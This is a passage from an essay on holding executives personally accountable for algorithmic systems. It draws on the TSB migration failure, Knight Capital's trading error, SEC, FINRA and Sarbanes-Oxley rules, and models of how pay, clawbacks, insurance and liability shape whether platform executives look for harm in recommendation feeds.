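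A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. The bank must first be satisfied that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. The regulators then review the application and interview about 5% of candidates. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. Firms can withdraw candidates who are about to be rejected, so the lack of rejections doesn't make approval a formality, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 98 applications were withdrawn for that reason.

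Once in the job, managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and to make sure it follows the regulators' rules. They can delegate work, but they must do so sensibly and keep checking on it. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on the firm's size and complexity. The standard applies to what the manager did, so a manager whose department fails is not automatically at fault.

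The commission wanted a tougher rule that would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps whenever something went wrong in their area. Parliament passed it in 2013 but repealed it before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

The "certification" part of the regime covers less senior staff who could still do serious damage. Their employer, not the regulator, must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Firms must also exchange references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder for someone with a bad record to start afresh at another bank.

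### The letter TSB relied on

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their accounts from a computer system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them all. SABIS, a technology subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the new system and was running it with the help of 85 subcontractors.

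Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had previously run. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how he satisfied himself that SABIS was ready.

About two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was "comfortable" the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern, and that three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed in writing that they were prepared. SABIS had asked for those confirmations only the day before. All but one of the assurances mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

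On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for the board. One paragraph said that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. Neither the 972-page main memorandum recommending the migration nor any other board paper included the letter.

The PRA concluded that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions and that Abarca had relied on it too heavily. Its criticisms amount to three questions he should have pursued:

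- Had SABIS examined its subcontractors' assurances critically, or only collected them?
- Were the outstanding tests and tasks now complete, and would SABIS and its subcontractors confirm this formally?
- Could SABIS run the whole bank's systems, given the trouble it was already having with the payments, mobile banking and cash machine services that had moved earlier?

Abarca could have asked all of these questions without reading any code. The immediate causes of the failure were largely faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA did not fine him for failing to spot them. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He had also played a key part in postponing the migration in 2017, when TSB was not ready.

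The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. He paid about 38 days' income, five years after the event. The two regulators fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, which is almost 600 times Abarca's fine. The published finding may have hurt him more than the money did, since any bank thinking of hiring him would read it.

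Abarca's statement of responsibilities made the investigation easier because it showed who was in charge of SABIS. It may also have made him a convenient target. In 2019, a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May had criticised the board for not challenging the timetable enough, yet Abarca appears to be the only individual the regulators fined over the migration. He had real authority over the work, so he was not a moral crumple zone. But a system built on named individuals can leave the directors who accepted his one paragraph largely unaccountable.

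### A certificate at Knight Capital

American regulators have relied more on requiring executives to certify compliance. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which applies to brokers whose computers send orders directly to stock exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to block orders that are obviously wrong or exceed preset financial limits, and must review those controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

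The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) shows how little such a certificate can achieve. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders, and no written procedure required a second person to check the work.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's programmers had reused the signal that once switched Power Peg on, so new orders reaching that server started it again. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop it, and nobody had retested the function.

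When the market opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The error ultimately cost Knight over $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raise an alarm or stop orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The technology team later removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

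Less than five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was an accident and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had already signed statements with a similar mistake, and all of them also believed the controls complied.

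Better wording would not have stopped any of the orders, because the problem was the review behind the nine signatures. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. They had also missed a warning in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that fault but, as the SEC noted, did not look for the underlying causes.

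Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC brought the case against the company, not its chief executive. A harsher penalty for signing might have made the chief executive ask more questions, but Knight already had a strong reason to prevent errors because it would lose its own money. Its bigger problem was that it didn't know enough about its weaknesses.

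### Registering the designers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, made the people who work more closely with the code accountable. Under a rule that took effect in January 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must pass an exam and register as a securities trader, and so must anyone who supervises that work day to day (FINRA, *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, 2016).

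FINRA wanted each firm to have one or more registered people who, between them, understood both the trading strategy and the code that carried it out. If a head trader designs the strategy and a lead developer runs the team that programs it, both must register, but a junior developer on the team usually doesn't have to. When a firm buys an algorithm and leaves it unchanged, the person who monitors its performance must still be registered.

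The rule would have given Knight's developers some knowledge of the regulations, but an exam about securities trading would not have taught them to check the eighth server. Registration also applies to people who may have no control over the budget or the deadline, while the chief executive who signs under the market access rule controls both but may know nothing about the software. The two rules therefore work better together than alone, provided that the designers can get their concerns to the chief executive.

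FINRA excluded algorithms that only produce trading ideas or recommend how to divide an investment, as long as they can't place orders. Software that recommends a purchase to a human adviser is therefore outside the rule, even if the adviser almost always agrees. That distinction looks less sensible for decision support than for trading, because reviewers easily follow bad advice.

### Signing the accounts

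The best-studied form of executive certification comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives and chief financial officers of listed companies must certify every quarterly and annual report. They vouch for the figures as far as they know and take responsibility for the internal controls used to produce them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

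Investors did not seem to learn much from the first sworn certifications of company accounts. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movements in share prices or trading when the statements arrived. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) did find that banks' shares rose, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge. Both studies measured how investors reacted to the certifications, which may differ from how executives responded to them.

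Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer to measuring conduct in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Managers can inflate reported profits through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. They can also change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Cohen and colleagues found that managers manipulated estimates increasingly from 1987 until the Act and less after it, while manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the Act and rose afterward.

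Business decisions are harder for an auditor to challenge and are usually legal, so managers appear to have switched to them as the safer method. The certificates don't fully explain this change, because the Act also tightened audits and the scandals themselves had made everyone more careful. But if a platform's executives had to certify that their feed does not maximise viewing time, they might similarly comply while maximising something else that rises with viewing time.

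Signed certifications were also less useful to prosecutors than they looked, because a conviction requires proof that the executive knew the statement was false, as well as proof that he or she made it. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried on Sarbanes-Oxley certification charges, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and implicated him, but Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

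### Opinions and records in Britain

Most of the evidence on the British regime comes from the PRA's 2020 evaluation. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and some of their senior managers, questioned its own supervisors, held interviews and examined its records. The table separates what people said from what the regulators recorded.

| Evidence | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers who said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry | Opinion | 94% of 117 |
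| Firms that said the same | Opinion | 96% of 119 |
| PRA supervisors who said it had helped them hold individuals to account | Opinion | About 70% |
| Bank employees who agreed that their leaders take responsibility | Opinion | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 |
| Reports to the PRA of senior managers disciplined for breaking conduct rules, over about four and a half years | Record | 16 |
| PRA investigations into individuals opened since January 2016 | Record | 26 |
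| Open FCA investigations into senior managers, April 2022 | Record | 47 |

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) regulates. A well-chosen sample of that size could still be informative. The bigger weakness is that managers were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

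The employees' answers, which come from an annual survey by an industry body, the Banking Standards Board, are more persuasive because employees had less reason to please the PRA. But more firms were joining the survey, so some of the increase may reflect who took part. In 2019, a third of employees did not agree that their leaders took responsibility.

Sixteen reports for about 7,850 senior roles works out to roughly one a year for every 2,200 roles. This low rate is hard to interpret, because managers may have behaved well or firms may have been reluctant to discipline them formally and tell the regulator. The PRA called the number of reports modest and planned to clarify what firms should report. It also found no clear sign that the regime had led firms to cut executives' pay more often after failures.

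Investigations are a weak measure too, because many end without a penalty. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, which gives the FCA's figure of 47, predicted more fines within one to two years. The best-known penalties have had little to do with supervising complex systems. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban him from senior roles for misleading the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Abarca's case is therefore unusual, and it is also the most relevant to algorithms.

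Few researchers could isolate the regime's effect on how banks behave, because it applied to every British bank from the same day. Insurers joined the full regime almost three years later but already had similar rules for their top managers, so they are a poor comparison. The Brexit referendum, three months after the regime began, would also have changed banks' behaviour.

A natural experiment in nineteenth-century New England provides better evidence that personal exposure affects bankers. When a bank failed, its shareholders, who included its managers, could lose more than they had invested. Creditors could usually pursue a wife's property as well, until state laws protected the property of women who married after a certain date. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

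Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared these managers' banks in *For Richer, for Poorer*. Banks whose managers had married after the change, and so had less at stake, borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. This is strong evidence that bankers take fewer risks when they could lose their own property. It is weaker evidence that the Senior Managers Regime has the same effect, because Abarca lost just over a month's income under it.

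### Accountability for AI, and a lighter regime

Britain has no law specifically about AI in finance, so its regulators rely on the Senior Managers Regime and other existing rules. In October 2025, David Geale of the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that FCA supervisors "are not coders" and would not examine individual models (*Oral evidence*, 2025). They ask what a product was designed to do, what results customers are getting and what controls the firm has. If the results are wrong, they expect the firm to find the cause, because "somebody is on the hook".

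This is consistent with the TSB case, where the PRA judged the questions an executive had asked, not his understanding of the software. But this approach relies heavily on the firms. Geale doubted that the FCA could spot a rogue piece of data itself. At the same hearing, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England cited a survey in which only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the complexity of the models they used.

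It may also be unclear which manager is accountable, a problem the law firm Addleshaw Goddard raises in a 2026 briefing. Suppose a bank's technology chief buys lending software, the head of mortgages uses it and the chief risk officer approves the cut-off for refusals. If the software turns out to discriminate, each manager can point to a statement of responsibilities that covers only part of the problem. Geale told the committee that the accountable person could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit, depending on where the technology was. A bank could settle this in advance by adding responsibility for the software to one manager's statement.

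In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI that could harm customers. In their April replies, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and emphasised that existing rules already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the Bank and the FCA nevertheless agreed to take steps.

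The committee's request was sensible. The "reasonable steps" standard is flexible enough to cover a technology that nobody foresaw in 2016, but a manager who has to guess what the regulator will later consider reasonable may avoid useful software or simply collect reassuring letters.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) sets out plans to reduce the burden on firms without undermining the regime's overall effect. The Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from legislation, so that the regulators could write lighter ones, and requiring advance approval for fewer senior roles. Named managers would still have to take reasonable steps. Dropping some annual certificates would probably do little harm, judging by Knight's, but giving up advance approval for a role would remove the regulators' best chance to keep an unsuitable person out of it.

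### From banks to feeds

A British bank that uses software to recommend mortgage refusals is already subject to the regime, and one of its senior managers should be able to explain how the software affects applicants. Nobody has an equivalent duty for how a social media feed is ranked. Ofcom's codes recommend similar statements of responsibilities, but these cover illegal content and the protection of children, not what a feed is designed to increase.

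A platform could easily copy some of finance's methods. Its statements of responsibilities could name the executive who answers for the feed's objective. That executive could then be held to the standard Abarca failed to meet. If a memo stated that a new ranking model was safe for teenagers, the executive would have to find out which tests were finished and who had checked them. A platform could also adapt FINRA's rule to decide which changes need a senior person's attention. FINRA generally counts a new benchmark for a trading strategy as a significant modification, but not a change of data supplier. By the same logic, a platform would treat a new objective as significant even if engineers changed only one line of code.

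Regulators can vet a bank's managers because banks need a licence to operate, which social media platforms generally don't. Requiring platforms to have licences would be dangerous, because a government that approves who runs a feed could favour someone who will promote its views.

Banks also have detailed rules to follow. Abarca's offence was failing to take reasonable steps to make TSB comply with the PRA's rules on outsourcing. A platform executive cannot breach a similar duty unless there is a standard the feed has to meet. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a broad standard for the largest platforms, but American law mostly does not.

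Losses in finance are easier to measure than harm from recommendation algorithms, and they often fall on the firm. Knight could state its loss in dollars, and TSB could count the customers affected, but in New Mexico the experts disagreed about whether social media had damaged teenagers' mental health. A trading error that costs $10 million a minute also gets a chief executive's attention even without a regulator, so Knight and the SEC had much the same interest in preventing one. A feed that keeps teenagers awake may increase revenue, so accountability rules for platforms would have to work against the company's financial interest.

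Bank supervisors also know the companies they oversee better than platform regulators do. The largest American banks have long had government examiners working in their offices, and the PRA often writes to a bank after a meeting to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Platform regulators depend more on what companies choose to measure and send them. The independent auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement will have access to the company's staff and systems, which is closer to the banking model, but the auditor's remit comes from one settlement and not from a general law.

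Platforms have an advantage over banks because they can usually restore the previous version of a feed within hours. TSB could not practically return to its old system once it had moved its customers, so Abarca had to get the decision right beforehand. Platform executives can therefore take more risks at launch than Abarca could, but they have less excuse for leaving a harmful version running.

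## What incentives would make executives supervise the algorithm?

Executives have a reason to look for harm in a recommendation algorithm if not looking would leave them worse off than finding it, but often it would not. An executive who finds a problem has to fix it, which usually slows growth, while one who never asked may face no penalty. Liability for failing to ask, a higher chance of detection and pay that depends less on engagement would all help, though insurance, executives' shareholdings and a founder's control can cancel much of the effect.

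### Why an executive may prefer not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked students to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When the screen showed that taking $6 would leave another student with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took the $5. In a second version, the screen hid the other student's payment. The $6 option was equally likely to hurt or help that student, and students could find out which with one free click. Almost half didn't click. When the $6 option did hurt the other student, most students took it.

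Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions that 6,531 people made in experiments of this kind. About 40% avoided the information, and people who could avoid it made unselfish choices about 16 percentage points less often than people who were told. The researchers add in *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, in Scientific American, that roughly another 40% sought the information to help others more. Some executives would presumably look without any threat. But the experiments involved small sums and strangers, and an executive has far more to lose from an unwelcome answer.

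Deliberate ignorance is hard to recognise from outside a company. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a campaign document for Meta's shareholders, describes an internal study that Meta halted in 2019. The study found that people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week were less anxious, depressed and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Both accounts could be true, and whether Meta then ran a sounder study would be better evidence of its motives.

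### A model of looking and not looking

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An executive can spend c, in time and research budget, to look for harm. A harm exists with probability q, and an executive who finds it must fix it and lose a bonus B. Looking therefore costs c + qB on average.

An executive who does not look keeps the bonus. If the harm exists, outsiders detect it with probability d, and the executive then pays a penalty D. Not looking costs qdD on average, so looking is the cheaper choice when

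qdD > c + qB, or D > (B + c/q)/d.

Let c = 1, q = 0.2, B = 10 and d = 0.3. Looking then costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and not looking costs 0.2 × 0.3 × D = 0.06 × D. Looking is less expensive only if the penalty D exceeds 50, five times the bonus. The real detection rate may be lower than 0.3. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light, and a feed that makes teenagers unhappy leaves less evidence than a false set of accounts.

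If liability requires actual knowledge, an executive who did not look is not liable. The comparison is then 3 against 0, so the executive does better by not looking, however severe the penalty for people who knew. American courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires someone to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who merely never asks for a report would usually escape liability.

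The table shows which term each measure changes and how large the penalty must then be.

| Measure | Change in the model | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for people who should have known | D applies to those who did not look | 50 |
| Audits and rewards for whistleblowers | d rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 25 |
| Pay tied less to engagement | B falls from 10 to 5 | 33 |
| A permanent research team | c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 42 |
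| Deferral and clawback | D rises, because there is more pay to lose; d might rise to 0.4, because there is more time to detect the harm | 37.5 |
| Certification | D applies to a false signature | 50, but no penalty works if only a knowing lie counts |

A duty to inquire can do more than the first row shows if it carries its own penalty. Suppose a regulator checks half of all executives and fines those who cannot show that they looked. Looking still costs 3, so any fine above 6 makes looking worthwhile. The fine can be much smaller than 50 because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a harm to happen and come to light. However, an inspector can easily check whether an executive asked a question, but not whether they wanted to know the answer.

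When harm is rare, with q at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the penalty must exceed 200, because the executive will usually bear the cost of looking and find nothing. Halving the bonus at stake lowers the required penalty only to 183, while halving the cost of looking lowers it to 117. For rare but serious harms, a company should therefore focus on reducing the cost of looking.

The model also assumes that an executive who finds a harm will fix it. An executive who kept quiet instead would keep the bonus but risk detection, so the penalty for hiding a known harm must exceed B/d, or about 33. Whistleblowers can reveal what the executive knew. In the United States, the SEC pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, but only if the case involves a breach of securities law. An employee who reports a harmful but lawful feed therefore has no claim to a reward. Frances Haugen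 fitted her complaints to this rule by arguing to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Pay can also unintentionally draw an executive's attention away from harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a head of product has one spare hour. Spending it on growth adds $500 to their expected bonus. Spending it on research about teenagers adds nothing, because the company has no good measure of how well they protect teenagers. If both tasks are equally tiring, they will spend the hour on growth, and a larger growth bonus will only shift more of their time to it. People motivated by pay will split their time between two such tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each. An employer who cannot measure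 the protection of teenagers may do better to pay a flat salary, as long as the person cares enough to do some of both anyway.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the work, with strong incentives for the person who does the measurable tasks and a flat salary for the person who does the rest. Platforms do something similar when they have separate growth and safety teams. But the safety team usually can't change the feed's objective, so its disputes with the growth team go to an executive whose pay may depend on growth.

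Adding a safety measure to executives' bonuses does not necessarily solve the problem. In April 2010 an explosion on Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. Part of the company's executive bonus depended on safety, which Transocean measured by the rate and potential severity of incidents across all its rigs. These figures were good, so the company called 2010 its best year for safety and paid some of that part of the bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

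Proxy Impact argues that Meta already has suitable data for setting executive pay, including its reports of child sexual abuse material. Those reports rose from 15.8 million in 2019 to 30.7 million in 2023, which could mean more abuse or better detection. They then fell by 6.9 million after Meta began encrypting messages, which made abuse harder to find. A bonus tied to reducing reports would have rewarded an executive for this drop in detection. Surveys of teenagers, such as the one Arturo Béjar sent to Mark Zuckerberg, would be a better basis for pay, particularly if outsiders ran them.

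### What Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet pay for

American companies disclose their top executives' pay in a proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists four priorities for the 2025 bonus, one of which was to "make progress on societal issues related to our business". None of the four had a target or a weight. A committee of directors set the payout at 115%, citing revenue, the growth and engagement of Meta's apps, new wearable devices and progress on AI. The board says it also considered societal issues, but its explanation of the payout mentions no result in that area.

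Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was more specific in its October 2025 proxy statement, disclosing that security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus. The directors scored him at 140% of target, mostly for activities such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Weeks after that financial year ended, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations.

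The same document contains a rare published example of executives' pay depending on visits to a social network. In the 2023 and 2024 financial years, "LinkedIn Sessions" made up 10% of the year's main score for performance-based stock, and the measure paid out at about 125% and 124% of target. Executives paid this way would have had a personal reason to prefer a feed that brought people back more often, though visits to LinkedIn are not harmful in themselves and the network is probably less dangerous to teenagers than Instagram. By 2025 Microsoft had replaced LinkedIn Sessions with measures of revenue.

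The directors of Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, ended senior executives' cash bonus in 2025 and moved its value into stock. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that this performance stock pays out according to how Alphabet's shares perform relative to those of other large companies. The chief executive's new award also depends on the value of Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Wing, which makes delivery drones. Neither measure covers the safety of YouTube's recommendations, except to the extent that safety affects Alphabet's share price.

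A small safety bonus would probably influence executives less than their large stock holdings. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, had a target bonus of about $2 million for 2025. If Meta copied Microsoft's 10%, about $200,000 of that would depend on safety. At the end of 2025, Cox held about $59 million in unvested stock (shares he would receive only if he stayed), so a 1% fall in Meta's share price would have cost him nearly three times as much as losing the whole safety portion. A safety scandal may also lower the share price, so the stock gives executives some reason to avoid one. According to Proxy Impact, Meta's share price dropped 8% after the verdicts of March 2026. The same month, Meta announced stock options for senior executives that would pay out in full only if the company reached a market value of $9 trillion by 2031, about six times its value at the time.

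Shareholders have shown little interest in changing this. Proxy Impact's proposal only asked Meta's board to report on whether it could include child safety in executive pay. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 169 million votes for it and 4.78 billion against. Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each, according to a shareholder proposal published as PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. But even if every vote in favour came from ordinary shares, only about 11% of the ordinary votes cast supported the proposal, so his control does not explain its defeat. By Proxy Impact's count, 54 to 59% of independent shareholders supported earlier proposals on child safety between 2021 and 2024. Investors may be more willing to ask for safety figures than to tie pay to them.

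Research gives the campaigners some support. Proxy Impact cites a 2025 study by Eliwa and colleagues, which used 36,055 yearly observations of companies in 40 countries. It found that companies that tied pay to environmental, social and governance goals had a smaller gap between their commitments and their practice. Flammer, Hong and Minor reported in 2019 that large American companies reduced their emissions after adopting similar pay schemes. Neither result shows that the pay caused all of the improvement, since companies that care about a goal are also more likely to tie pay to it. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the effect of a feed on teenagers.

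### Taking pay back

A clawback recovers pay that an executive has already received. Meta's policy allows this only for certain incentive pay, and only after the company has to correct its accounts because of a serious breach of financial reporting rules. Alphabet adopted its policy in October 2023 to comply with an SEC rule that has a similar trigger. Neither policy would recover pay from an executive who suppressed research on teenagers but reported revenue correctly.

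A company can choose a broader trigger for taking back executives' pay. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers set employees aggressive sales targets, and staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have wanted. The bank could easily count the accounts, but not how many customers had consented to them. In 2016 and 2017 the board took back or cancelled about $135 million in pay from the former chief executive and the head of the retail bank. The board acted only after a public scandal, so the threat of losing pay had not prevented the problem.

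Clawbacks may also change the form of misconduct. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), Chan, Chen and colleagues studied companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Managers manipulated accounting estimates less but cut or shifted real spending more, and the total amount of manipulation did not fall. The same shift followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If a clawback were tied to viewing time, platform executives could similarly have the feed maximize the number of sessions instead. A clawback for ignoring or concealing evidence of harm would be harder to evade because it would apply whichever measure the feed used.

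Deferring executives' pay suits algorithms whose effects take years to become public. Meta's regular stock awards vest in equal parts every quarter over four years. On that schedule, an executive granted stock in March 2018, soon after Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions", would have received seven eighths of it by September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published Haugen's documents. If the stock had instead vested all at once after five years, the board could still have cancelled the whole award.

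Deferring pay for longer is not always better, though. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows mathematically that moderate deferral can make bank managers more careful, but very strict requirements backfire because banks respond by redesigning the rest of the pay package.

### Who really pays the penalty?

Executives respond to the part of a penalty they expect to pay themselves. If insurance or the employer covers 90%, a penalty in the model has to exceed 500 to have the same effect as one above 50 that the executive pays in full.

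Meta has agreed to cover its directors' and executives' legal fees, judgments, fines and settlements in cases arising from their work, including cases of negligence and "active or passive wrongdoing". Delaware law limits this cover, for instance by excluding people who acted in bad faith. Meta also buys liability insurance for its directors and executives. It argues that it needs these protections to attract good people, but acknowledges that they may discourage shareholders from suing. The $190 million privacy settlement showed that insurers can pay even when directors are accused of disloyalty to their own company.

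Insurers could in principle make up for this by charging careless companies more or insisting on better controls. Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor how companies were run. Urosevic (2026), in *Meta's $16.68 billion child safety settlement is a D&O and tech benchmark*, suggests that boards compare the settlement amount with their own policy limits. If a board responded only by buying more cover, it would protect itself without making the company's users any safer.

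Some losses remain uninsured. Proxy Impact notes that a Delaware court, in a ruling reported in March 2026, found that Meta's general liability insurers need not defend it against child-safety claims because those claims arise from intentional design choices. That leaves more of the cost with the company, but not with the people who made the choices. Britain's FCA makes individuals bear the fines it imposes on them by forbidding their firms to pay and forbidding insurance against the fines. The SEC similarly bars companies from compensating executives for pay they lose under its clawback rule.

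Even an uninsured fine may be too small to matter. Cox received stock worth about $49 million in 2025, so a $1 million fine would have equaled about a week's worth of that stock. An executive paid that much might worry more about a ban from senior roles, a published finding or a few days of testimony.

Zuckerberg is even harder to influence through pay. He takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or stock awards, so the board has almost nothing to cut or take back. Based on Meta's figures, he owned about 340 million shares, worth roughly $225 billion, at the end of 2025. Directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them. He also outvoted the other shareholders in May 2026, when about 87% of the ordinary votes cast supported an annual vote on executive pay and about 85% supported one vote per share.

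Meta's board has been more concerned with keeping Zuckerberg. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) reports that directors agreed in October to create non-voting stock that could help him pay a proposed state tax on billionaires, if he stays for eight years. Two months earlier, the company had agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over child safety. Shareholders may well want him to stay, but the deal shows that a founder in his position has little to fear from directors.

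### What could go wrong

Executives who fear blame may protect themselves with paperwork. The closest good evidence comes from medicine. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan found that when American states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had therefore probably protected the doctor more than the patient. A vague duty to supervise an algorithm could produce similar waste. Regulators can limit it by asking what an executive learned and changed, instead of how many reports they received.

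Companies may also appoint someone to take the blame, as some drug companies reportedly did. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted in 2022 of concealing from the FTC that hackers had stolen customers' data. Sullivan had arranged to pay the hackers, but evidence at the trial indicated that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew about the payment, and prosecutors did not charge him. At a platform, the duty should therefore belong to someone who can change the feed's objective.

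Talented people might refuse a job that carries personal liability. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that India's 2013 increase in the liability of independent directors deterred people, particularly from companies with high legal risks and low directors' fees. This is a real concern with outside directors, who earn relatively little and depend on what managers tell them. It is less of a concern with a chief product officer whose reported pay was $21.7 million, and a candidate who turns down such a job to avoid answering for the feed may also be the wrong person for it.

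A more serious objection is that these incentives could make executives too cautious. Recommendation algorithms also help people, and changing them can help more. Lin, Liu and Manso (2021) found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* that after several American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, companies there spent more on research and produced more patents. The threat of lawsuits had apparently discouraged worthwhile risks.

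Removing liability has costs as well. In 2001 Nevada greatly reduced the personal liability of directors and officers. *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) found that the value and performance of companies incorporated there declined afterwards. Both studies concern shareholders' losses, not harm to users, so they are not enough to decide how strict a rule for platforms should be.

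Based on the model, courts could reduce excess caution without giving up the incentive to investigate. That incentive depends on the difference between the expected penalty for investigating and for not investigating. A higher penalty mostly makes everyone timid if courts punish careful and careless executives alike whenever something goes wrong. But it gives executives a strong reason to investigate if those who do so and respond reasonably are safe from punishment, even when their decisions turn out badly. As in finance, executives would need guidance on what counts as reasonable.

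### Fining the company instead

A large enough penalty on the company could make individual penalties unnecessary. Polinsky and Shavell set out the reasoning in a 1993 article on whether employees should face fines and imprisonment when their company is already liable. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to discipline careless managers, and it usually knows better than a prosecutor who they are. It can also change their bonuses, which a regulator would struggle to do well.

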